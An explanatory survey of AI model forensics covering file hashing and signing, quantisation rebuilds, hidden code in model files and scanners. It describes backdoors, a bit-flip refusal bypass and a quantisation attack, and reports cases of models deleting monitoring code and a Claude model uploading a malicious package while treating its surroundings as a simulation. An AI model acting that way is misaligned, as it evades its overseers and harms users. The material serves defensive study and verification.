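# Model forensics for AI systems: verifying the model file and analysing the deployed model's behaviour

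## What model forensics examines

Model forensics is the examination of an AI model as evidence. An examiner may want to know whether a file is the model its developer published, which earlier model it descends from, who changed it, whether its behaviour has changed since someone approved it for use, what training text a user could extract from it, or why it took a particular action. These questions need different evidence, and an examiner who answers one learns little about the others. For example, a model can match the published files byte for byte and still reproduce private records from its training data.

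Model forensics grew out of digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers for courts and investigators. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a branch of digital forensics for failures in AI systems. They made model forensics a separate part of that branch, covering cases where the fault lies in the model itself, for instance because someone tampered with it or swapped it on its way to the user. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, object that a definition based on failure excludes models that worked as designed and helped someone commit a crime. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, define model forensics more broadly, as forensic analysis of the model and of evidence directly related to its operation, with conclusions that others can reproduce and audit.

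Chen and colleagues divide model forensics into six categories. They write about radio networks, but the categories would fit any model, and five of them come from earlier work by Baggili and Behzadan. Authentication establishes whether a model is the authorised one. Ballistics, named after tracing a bullet to a gun, tries to identify the model's type and maker. Extraction copies a closed model's behaviour into a stand-in that the examiner can test freely. Performance forensics looks for the causes of failure, and malware forensics looks for hidden malicious behaviour. Chain of custody is the documented record of who made, held, changed and transferred the model.

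Model forensics investigates the AI model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that some authors instead use "AI forensics" to mean using AI tools to help detectives.

### Two uses of the name

Security and assurance practitioners use "model forensics" to mean checks on a model's integrity, ancestry and behaviour. *Model forensics and the new frontier of AI trust*, an article by the consultancy Guidehouse, divides the work in two. Static forensics examines the stored files to establish whether the weights are intact, where they came from and who has held them. Dynamic forensics examines the running model to establish what outputs to expect, whether it repeats memorised text, and whether its behaviour drifts (changes over time). This division of the evidence does not exactly match the academic categories. Chen and colleagues,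 for example, count both file hashes and a model's responses to secret test queries as evidence of authenticity, though only the queries require running the model.

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their developers intend, use the term "model forensics" for a different inquiry. After a model has taken an alarming action, such as deleting code that monitors it, they investigate whether it knowingly acted against its users' wishes or was confused. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot settle this question. A companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls the work model forensics.

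The two uses are related. *Towards AI Forensics* (2020), a digital-forensics paper, already treated the identity of an AI system and its "motives" as parts of one task.

### What a deployed model consists of

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into token probabilities:

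p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator chooses the temperature, T. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The model computes many intermediate values, called activations, between the input and the scores. Activations differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language that comes before the answer and that the customer may never see.

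The weights are only one part of what a customer uses, and a change to any of the others can change the output.

| Part | What it does | How a change alters behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine every prediction | Further training or a direct edit changes the predictions themselves |
| Configuration | Fixes the number and size of the layers and how the model keeps track of word order | A wrong value can stop the model from loading, or let it load and handle long texts badly |
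| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens and gives each a number | If someone swaps two numbers, the model receives one word in place of another |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, user messages and replies into the single text that the model receives | An edit can insert instructions that the user never sees |
| Adapters | Add a small set of extra weights to the main ones | An adapter can change skills or refusals while the main weight files stay intact |
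| Bundled code | Loads or runs a model of unusual design | It can alter inputs and outputs, or run commands on the host machine |
| Serving software | Loads the model, picks each token, routes requests and filters replies | Other sampling settings, lower precision or a new filter give different text from the same weights |
| System prompt | Gives the operator's standing instructions at the head of the conversation | One added sentence can change the model's tone or what it will agree to do |

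The artifact consists of the stored files, including the weights and the bundled code. Whoever runs the model usually controls the serving software and the system prompt, so a customer can verify every file in the artifact and still not know how the service will behave. For example, changing the temperature (T) changes the token probabilities without changing any weights. If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the likelier one is chosen 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 88 per cent at T = 0.5.

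Larger systems add tools that the model can call and a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents from which the software copies passages into the prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list both among the things an investigator has to preserve to replay an incident, along with the random seed, the routing of requests between models and any updates by the provider. Even with all of these preserved, the replay may differ from the original incident.

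### How one model becomes another

Developers rarely train a model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on new examples to change its weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone during training and trains a much smaller set of numbers. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The software then uses W + BA in place of W, sometimes with a scaling factor on BA. The developer can ship B and A as a small separate file or permanently add their product to W. If the product is added to W, there is no adapter file for an examiner to notice.

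Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights, so the result has several parent models. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. The model's behaviour changes slightly, but the new file's bytes have little in common with the old file's.

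In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student need not inherit any weights and may have a different architecture, so comparing weights can fail to show that one model was distilled from the other. In a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) lists distinguishing fine-tuning from distillation as an open problem.

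All of these are ordinary engineering, and a difference between two files is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. But attackers can use the same techniques. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a request contains a particular phrase, and then leave a security hole. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data or by fine-tuning a finished model. Testers who do not know the phrase will probably never see the behaviour. Staeves and colleagues add that an investigator can rarely determine from behaviour alone whether somebody put any unwanted trait there or it emerged by accident in training.

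### Exact and statistical checks

Comparing cryptographic hashes shows whether two files are identical. A hash is a short string, 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256 function, that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. If the hash of a download matches the hash the developer published, the download is the published file. The developer can also use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the hash, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature ties the file to the holder of the secret key but doesn't show how the model behaves.

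Hashes cannot show whether two different files are related, though, and a legitimate quantised copy fails the comparison just as a sabotaged one does. To investigate whether one model descends from another, what a remote service is running or whether a model has memorised training data, examiners therefore usually measure a resemblance and judge whether it is too strong to be chance. These judgements have error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases a test flags when there is nothing to find. A test with a false-alarm rate of one per cent, run on a thousand unrelated models, will wrongly flag about ten of them. Baggili and Behzadan note that the guidelines American federal courts use for scientific evidence include whether a procedure has a known error rate.

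A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were nothing to find, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues give an example in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Alice trains a model and releases its weights, and Bob produces text with a model that may derive from hers. The null hypothesis is that Bob's model or text is independent of Alice's randomised training run. In a simpler version of such a test, Alice scores how closely Bob's model resembles hers, then does the same for 999 models that she knows are unrelated to hers. If Bob's model scores highest, her p-value is 1 in 1,000.

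That does not make it 99.9 per cent certain that Bob copied, because the figure depends on the comparison group. If the 999 models all learned from quite different data, Bob's may stand out only because he used data like Alice's. Finlayson cautions that "Similarity is not provenance". Models with similar data and architectures can look identical in behaviour without any copying.

### Levels of access

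What an examiner can establish depends heavily on how much of the model they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their whole account of the field on the distinction between white-box access (the weights, the training data and the records of how the model was made), grey-box access (the logs, prompts and retrieval store of a deployment, without the weights) and black-box access (inputs and outputs only). A finer scale of files, activations, token probabilities and text is more useful for individual techniques. "Black box" covers the last two. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for instance, applies the label to a method that compares two models' raw token scores, which many text-only services do not supply.

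An examiner who has the model files can compute hashes, look for hidden code, compare the weights with those of a suspected ancestor and subtract one set from the other to see what a modification changed. She can also run the model herself, which gives her every lower level of access. The files normally do not show who made a change, so she needs signatures or custody records to establish that. They also do not include the training data, which only fully open projects such as OLMo publish along with the weights and the training code.

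Activations show what happens inside the model on a given input. Anyone who has the model files can record activations, and a developer could also let an outside auditor read them without handing over the weights. They are mainly useful for investigating backdoors and why the model took an action. Baggili and Behzadan cite work that detected backdoors by analysing activation values.

Some services return token probabilities with their text. These help detect memorisation, because a model tends to give unusually high probability to passages it saw in training. They also help identify the model. In Finlayson's research, a single full set of token scores was enough to do this, because the scores carry a geometric pattern that comes from the model's weights.

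Many endpoints (network services that answer requests with a model the customer cannot inspect) return only text, but that text still reveals a good deal. For example, if a service is repeatedly asked for a random letter and only ever answers a, c, f, k or z, then according to Finlayson the software probably keeps only the five most likely tokens at each step. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another by comparing their outputs. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, work on identifying the base model behind an anonymous chatbot.

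Finlayson also recalls that in September 2024 a developer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Three days later, a user alleged that the service offered under that name was really Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt in front of it and a filter that removed the word "claude". If true, this was substitution, which means serving a different model under the advertised name. Hashing the published weights could not have confirmed or refuted the allegation, because it concerned what the service was running.

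Investigators can also use text-level methods to study the reasons for a model's action. Aditya and Gerson used only these methods in *Why Did My Model Do That?* They read the chain of thought for hypotheses, then changed details of the situation and ran the model again. This requires the chain of thought, the full transcript and a setting that the investigator can recreate, which is more than an ordinary customer has. Anthropic had such material internally when it examined why its Claude Mythos 5 model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The material included a chain of thought in which the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

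Staeves and colleagues graded forensic questions by whether investigators already have techniques to answer them. They judged that established techniques can determine whether someone replaced a model during deployment and what actions an AI system performed. In their judgement, questions about memorisation, model theft and a model's intended purpose need new techniques, even when the investigator has the final model and its training checkpoints. These grades reflect current forensic practice. Researchers do have tests for memorisation and for whether one model descends from another, but the tests vary in reliability and investigators have not yet adopted them as standard tools.

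Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented incident through the three kinds of access. An AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The authors give this finding high confidence. The firm has logs, prompts and the retrieval store, and can show that the suspicious document in the store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The authors give this finding medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs, so it can demonstrate a pattern of harm but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The grades are the authors' own, and nobody has yet tried their procedure on a body of real investigations. Still, the regulator's position looks realistic, including the fact that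 the provider has already updated the model by the time the regulator examines it.

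## Checking that the weight files are unaltered

Comparing a file's hash with the published one is useful only if the published hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a file on a download site can often replace the hash printed next to it, so developers need a way to vouch for the hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for doing this with digital signatures. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

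### Signing and verifying a model step by step

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains the process in the most detail and recommends the OpenSSF format. The steps are:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. Any later change to a file will then produce a mismatch. The program can hash sections of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.

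2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. Having one manifest for the whole model stops an attacker from mixing genuine files from different releases, such as new weights with an old tokenizer.

3. The program signs the manifest with a secret key. An attacker who alters a file and corrects its hash in the manifest still can't produce a valid signature for the new list. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

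4. The signer ties the key to an identity. Otherwise an attacker could sign a tampered model with a key of her own, and the signature would be mathematically valid. A company can use a conventional certificate for this, or it can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, a developer or an automated training job proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Google (2025) favours Sigstore because developers then have no long-lived keys to look after and replace if someone steals them.

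5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no deletions. If an insider signs a rogue model in the company's name, the company can find the entry. The log also lets users verify the model after the short-lived certificate has expired.

6. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the user's own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if every file the user needs matches.

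A rogue insider could release a model as if the company had signed it, and the log would expose the signature only if someone was watching the log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* accordingly tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it says the log prevents such a release.

CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It advises users to verify the model straight after downloading it, and ideally again just before loading it, because someone could change the files on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi, whose work on faster hashing appears below, also argue for repeated checks, citing an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

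Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only for users who know in advance whose signature to expect and who reject models without it. The signature is a separate file, so a distributor who tampers with a model can leave it out. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is therefore too broad.

### What a mismatch shows

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up about 14 GB. If one of its 112 billion bits flips, about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash will change, and verification will fail. The effect on the model depends on which bit flipped. In the common fp16 format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.02 changes the weight by less than a tenth of one per cent, which nobody is likely to notice. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns 0.02 into about 1,311. Either flip produces an unrelated-looking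 hash, so the examiner can't tell from the hash how serious the change is.

A 4-bit copy of the same model, at about 3.5 GB plus some scaling factors, would usually give similar answers, though nearly every byte would differ. Its hash would fail to match the original's, just like that of the file with one flipped bit.

A hash mismatch does not show how large the difference is or what it means. The manifest can narrow the search to one file, and separate hashes for each layer would narrow it further. To learn more, the examiner has to compare the weights or run both models.

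### The cost of hashing very large models

Hashing takes time because a conventional hash function processes a file in order, with each step depending on the one before. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that took up 8.6 GB in their tests, needed up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that rate, the 14 GB model would need about 42 seconds. This delay is tolerable once, but it is a burden for an operator who wants to check the model every time a server starts.

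Sentry does the hashing on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. If one block changes, Sentry only has to recompute the hashes on the path from that block to the top of the tree.

The speedup depended on the hash function. With SHA-3, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL 269 times faster than the ordinary processor did. With SHA-256, which is more widely used, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across models and designs, because modern processors have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the speedup with SHA-256 reached 52 times. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A slower version also gives a hash for each layer, which is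 useful when a developer claims to have fine-tuned only some layers.

These results have practical limits. GPT2-XL was the largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, and it is small by current standards. A Merkle tree's top hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, so the developer and the user have to use the same method. Sentry hashes the weights as they are stored in GPU memory, so the configuration, tokenizer and chat template still need ordinary file hashes.

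Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, take a similar approach on Intel GPUs, aimed at models over 100 GB. They say it cuts the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, but their figures for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They say SHA-256 can take several minutes on 100 GB, but also that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. They also mention a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which could only apply to weights already in the GPU's memory. The connection they describe between main memory and the GPU carries 32 GB a second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds.

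### Quantised copies and the signed original

Faster hashing doesn't help a user whose copy is supposed to differ from the original. People who run open models on their own computers typically use quantised copies, usually made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026) examine how this affects the chain of trust in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows who made it. Someone who planted a backdoor while quantising could produce an equally valid signature.

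A user could check the copy by repeating the quantisation from the signed original and comparing hashes. For this to work, the process has to give the same bytes every time. Liu and Tsai write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file and W is the original weights. The recipe, θ, sets the precision of each part of the model. C is calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the computing environment, including the version of the quantising program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. A signature on W fixes only one of these inputs.

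In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings used for quantisation, so none met Liu and Tsai's standard for independent verification. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148, and 19 recorded the llama.cpp version.

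The result of zero follows partly from the test's design, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. A patient user may still be able to reproduce a file without that record by trying likely environments until the hashes match. They showed that this works for at least three of the 198.

They then tried to rebuild published files from four repositories of Qwen models, and later from one of IBM's Granite models. They chose a publisher that discloses more than most. They compared the tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a model, but not the metadata. The table gives their results for one common 4-bit format on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs.

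| Model | Tensors in the file | Exact matches using the published description | Exact matches after adding the full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 (the standard recipe was already right) |

The published descriptions named the format but left out that the publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision. A user can recover the full recipe from the header of the quantised file. The publisher had made the Qwen2.5-7B file with an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on which processor instructions are available. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one.

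With default settings, a machine with an ARM processor, such as those in recent Macs, and an x86 machine produced different files in three of the four formats tested, because of a difference in rounding. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. This tiny difference can change which scaling factor the quantising program chooses for a group of weights when two candidates are almost tied. Turning off the combined operation made the files identical in all four formats. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

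The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the same sample text, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000, yet using the recalculated data changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised file. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file along with its hash.

#### Telling tampering from rounding

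If a rebuild can differ from the published file without tampering, a user might hope to recognise tampering by the size of the changes to the weights. Liu and Tsai tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing a rounding setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a stored 4-bit value by one step typically changed its weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

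A test that counted large changes detected randomly placed edits once they affected between 0.02 and 0.2 per cent of the weights, depending on how much the user knew about the original environment. A user who knew little could miss about two million edits.

A deliberate attack needed far fewer. Liu and Tsai edited the numbers that represent a single word, keeping each edit too small for the test to count, and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, so a small numerical difference does not guarantee safety.

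#### Making quantised copies verifiable

Liu and Tsai conclude that users should rely on exact rebuilding, and they propose two changes to make it possible. First, llama.cpp should use the reproducible rounding setting by default. A developer had already submitted this change, but the project had not accepted it as of September 2026. Second, whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest that includes the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration data and the environment. Independent parties could then rebuild the file and post the results to a transparency log, so most users would not have to rebuild it themselves.

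Checking a random sample of the file would be cheaper but would miss small changes. If an attacker alters m of the N blocks in a file and the user rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the probability of catching the attacker is at least

1 − exp(−km/N)

A quantised 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks. For a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered block, the user has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks if the attacker altered 100, or 95 per cent of the file if the attacker altered only one.

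The proposal would make quantisation much easier to audit, but the evidence is still narrow, since the experiments cover llama.cpp on ordinary processors and mostly one family of models. Quantisation on GPUs may not be as reproducible. Exact rebuilding also can't catch an attack hidden in the original weights, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the same malicious file. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper by Egashira and colleagues, in which an attacker prepares full-precision weights that turn malicious once someone quantises them.

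### Problems that a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, so a model that was bad when the developer signed it will still carry a valid signature. A developer can add signed claims about test scores or training methods, but the signature shows only who made the claims, and the user still has to decide whether to believe them.

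The signer may also be someone other than the model's original developer. NVIDIA's catalogue, for example, shows a "Signed" badge on a version of Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. To check whether the weights are the ones Meta released, a user would need a hash or signature from Meta.

If a model has no signature, the user has only the publisher's reputation and any available hashes to rely on. A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering, because many honest publishers don't sign their models. Comparing copies from independent sources would expose a change made at one source, but not a change made before the model reached any of them.

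A signature may not cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. The OpenSSF format can cover the whole release, but a user who checks only the weights can miss an edited configuration or chat template. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 papers on backdoors planted in the chat template, which leave the weights unchanged. A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so a hash of the whole file would reveal the edit. The tensor comparisons in Liu and Tsai's rebuilding experiment would miss it, which is one reason their proposed manifest lists the template separately. A hash also can't show whether bundled code is safe to run when the model loads.

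Finally, the check covers only the files, and only at the time the user runs it. Once the model is running, its weights are in memory, where a hardware fault or an attacker can change them without touching the files. Spoczynski and Melara list software bugs that overwrite memory and malicious devices that write to it directly. *PrisonBreak*, a 2024 paper by Coalson and colleagues that Liu and Tsai cite, reports bypassing language models' refusals with at most 25 targeted bit flips. An accidental flip is unlikely to do anything so specific, but it could still damage the model's answers.

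An operator can look for such changes by hashing the weights in memory at intervals. Spoczynski and Melara give an example with a check every 30 seconds. Serving software may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them, so the operator may need to record a reference hash just after loading. Periodic checks would miss a change that an attacker makes and reverses between them. An attacker who controls the machine might also fake the results, so Spoczynski and Melara want to combine the checks with attestation from the processor. Sentry assumes that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU's memory, so it doesn't address later changes.

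### How widely developers sign models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. It calls itself the first major model hub to do this.

NVIDIA's signing procedure has two weaknesses. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature does not protect against changes made between training and release. It also tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could in principle replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate through another route, or by keeping a copy from an earlier download and investigating if it changes.

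It is less clear how widely models are signed on Kaggle and Hugging Face, two large public sites for sharing models. When Sigstore announced version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025, it suggested that developers could build signing into both sites, which could then sign models as users upload them and display the result of each check. The announcement is not evidence that either site had done this. Gan and Ghodsi noted later that year that model pages on Hugging Face may list file hashes if the publisher supplies them, but that users have no sure way to verify them. Liu and Tsai's 2026 survey of Hugging Face looked for records of how publishers had quantised their models and did not measure how many models were signed. They describe the AI industry as still adopting signing, and the only catalogue they name is NVIDIA's.

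## Finding hidden code in model files

A valid signature shows who published a model, but the publisher may have hidden code in the files that runs when someone loads them. This code can copy passwords or let an attacker control the machine remotely, with the same privileges as the user who loaded the model, and it can do so without affecting the model's answers.

### Why loading a model can run code

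A framework is a software library for building and running models, such as PyTorch. It saves a model by converting the objects in memory into a file, and loads the model by rebuilding the objects from that file. Many PyTorch files use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions, which Python carries out in order as it reads them. Typically, Python takes some numbers, imports a function and calls it on the numbers.

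Loading a pickle file can call functions, and genuine models need these calls, for example to turn a block of numbers into a weight matrix. But the file can name almost any function on the machine, including one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs as soon as the user loads the file, and the load may still produce a working model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that pickle remains common even though Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted pickle files.

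Other formats can also run code. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the .keras format, which was supposed to be safe. The Keras framework builds whatever components the file lists, and an attacker could exploit this to run their own code, even with safe mode on. Models for TensorFlow, another framework, can contain ordinary operations that read files or use the network. An attacker can misuse these operations, which run when the model makes a prediction, after it has appeared to load cleanly.

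Some models have designs that the standard libraries don't support. Their developers add Python code to the repository, and a configuration file specifies which code the library should load. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to load this code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

This safeguard failed in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for generating images, video and audio. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced several flaws to the same cause: the library checked for custom code and loaded it at different times. While downloading a model, the library read the configuration and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not approved. It later read the files again and determined separately which code to load. If it found code that the check had missed, it ran that code without asking.

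In one variant, an attacker changed the repository between two download requests. The attacker had only about 0.3 seconds, so this would rarely work against a particular user, but repeated attempts on a popular repository could catch some users. In another, the user loaded the model from a local folder, so the library skipped the download step, which included the check. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads custom code. Zaban and Shani demonstrated the flaws but reported no attacks that used them. They advise users to request a specific version of a repository, so that its owner can't change the files between review and loading.

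### What weight-only formats leave open

A weight-only format such as safetensors stores the weights as plain numbers, with their names and dimensions. It has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the weights cannot run hidden code, as loading a pickle file can. The user still needs code that defines the model's design and prepares its inputs. If that code comes from the same untrusted repository, the user has to trust the repository anyway.

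In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, the security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that a fake copy of the model's repository repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords and other data. A safe weight format would not have protected anyone who ran the script, because the harmful code was outside the weights.

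Before Hugging Face removed it, the repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes someone almost certainly inflated these figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, which is evidence of fake likes. The downloads may have been fake too, so the download count is a poor guide to how many people ran the script.

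### Static scanning

A static scanner reads a file without loading it. For a pickle file, it lists the functions that the file's instructions would import and call, then compares them with a set of rules. ModelScan and PickleScan use denylists of functions considered dangerous. Fickling uses an allowlist, so it flags anything outside a set of trusted libraries. PickleBall builds an allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code.

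Denylists miss attacks that use an unlisted function to do the same job. Scanners can also fail to open an archive that the framework can open. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four static scanners on 25 published variants of pickle attacks. ModelScan caught 9, and the best of the four, ModelAudit, caught 19.

Scanning rules also lag behind new flaws. For an earlier paper, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio and other researchers uploaded working exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face had already added a rule for the .keras flaw, but some of its other scanners still missed it.

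Static scanners also raise many false alarms, because a function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 publicly shared models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only 8, or about 1 in 70, were malicious.

### Dynamic scanning

A dynamic scanner loads the file in an isolated environment and usually records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network. Some scanners also run the model on made-up input. How an attacker encoded or packaged the code matters less, because the code still has to make system calls to do harm. Ali and Case's dynamic scanner, ModelShield, detected all 25 pickle variants and four attacks that misused TensorFlow operations.

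The main difficulty is separating the model's actions from the framework's, since loading a model can produce thousands of harmless system calls. An earlier tool, ModelTracer, looks for a short list of suspicious calls and commands. Digregorio and colleagues found that it flagged a harmless model because a library loaded alongside the model had opened a network socket.

Dynamic scanning misses code that does not run during the test. The code may run only on a particular input or date, with a software package that the scanner lacks, or on another operating system. A scanner that only loaded the weights from the fake Privacy Filter repository would not have run the script. The script's harmful stage also worked only on Windows, whereas ModelShield and the tool that Digregorio and colleagues built both run on Linux.

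### Checking actions against a list for each phase

Digregorio and colleagues built their tool, RE-MOAT, on the observation that models running in the same framework perform much the same actions on the host machine. PyTorch models, for example, load in similar ways, whereas different text editors may have good reasons to open quite different files. The tool can therefore use a short list of expected actions and treat anything else as suspicious. Each list covers one framework during one phase of use, such as loading or inference (making predictions).

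RE-MOAT works in four steps:

1. It translates system calls into actions and keeps the details that matter for security. Reading the model file and reading the machine's password file count as different actions.

2. It selects the list of expected actions for the framework and phase. The researchers prepared the lists by running 600 harmless models that they had generated, plus about 1,000 from Hugging Face. They checked each new action by hand to make sure that a malicious model could not abuse it. The five lists contain 27 different entries in total.

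3. It loads the framework and its supporting libraries before recording starts. This keeps their start-up activity out of the results.

4. It records system calls only while the chosen phase is running and logs any action that is not on the list.

The researchers first tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks. These exploited eight publicly known flaws and one Keras flaw that was not yet public, and also misused TensorFlow operations. RE-MOAT detected all 31 without any rules written for them. This is good evidence that it can detect unfamiliar techniques, although most of the attacks had similar goals, such as stealing a file or contacting a server, which produce system calls that are easy to spot.

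#### The scan of Hugging Face

The researchers then collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They excluded 10,815 that needed additional software and analysed the other 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers inspected them and confirmed that all were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running operating-system commands to giving an attacker remote control.

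RE-MOAT raised no false alarms, which is impressive on this scale. If the files are representative, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1 in 26,000. The researchers did not inspect the files that RE-MOAT had not flagged, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They also analysed only what happens when a model is loaded. This limitation could be important, because 19 of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's later scan acted only when in use.

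RE-MOAT has no defence against malicious code that acts harmlessly when it detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no model file that did this. However, the program that the fake Privacy Filter script downloaded checked for virtual machines and debugging tools, so attackers in this field already use the technique.

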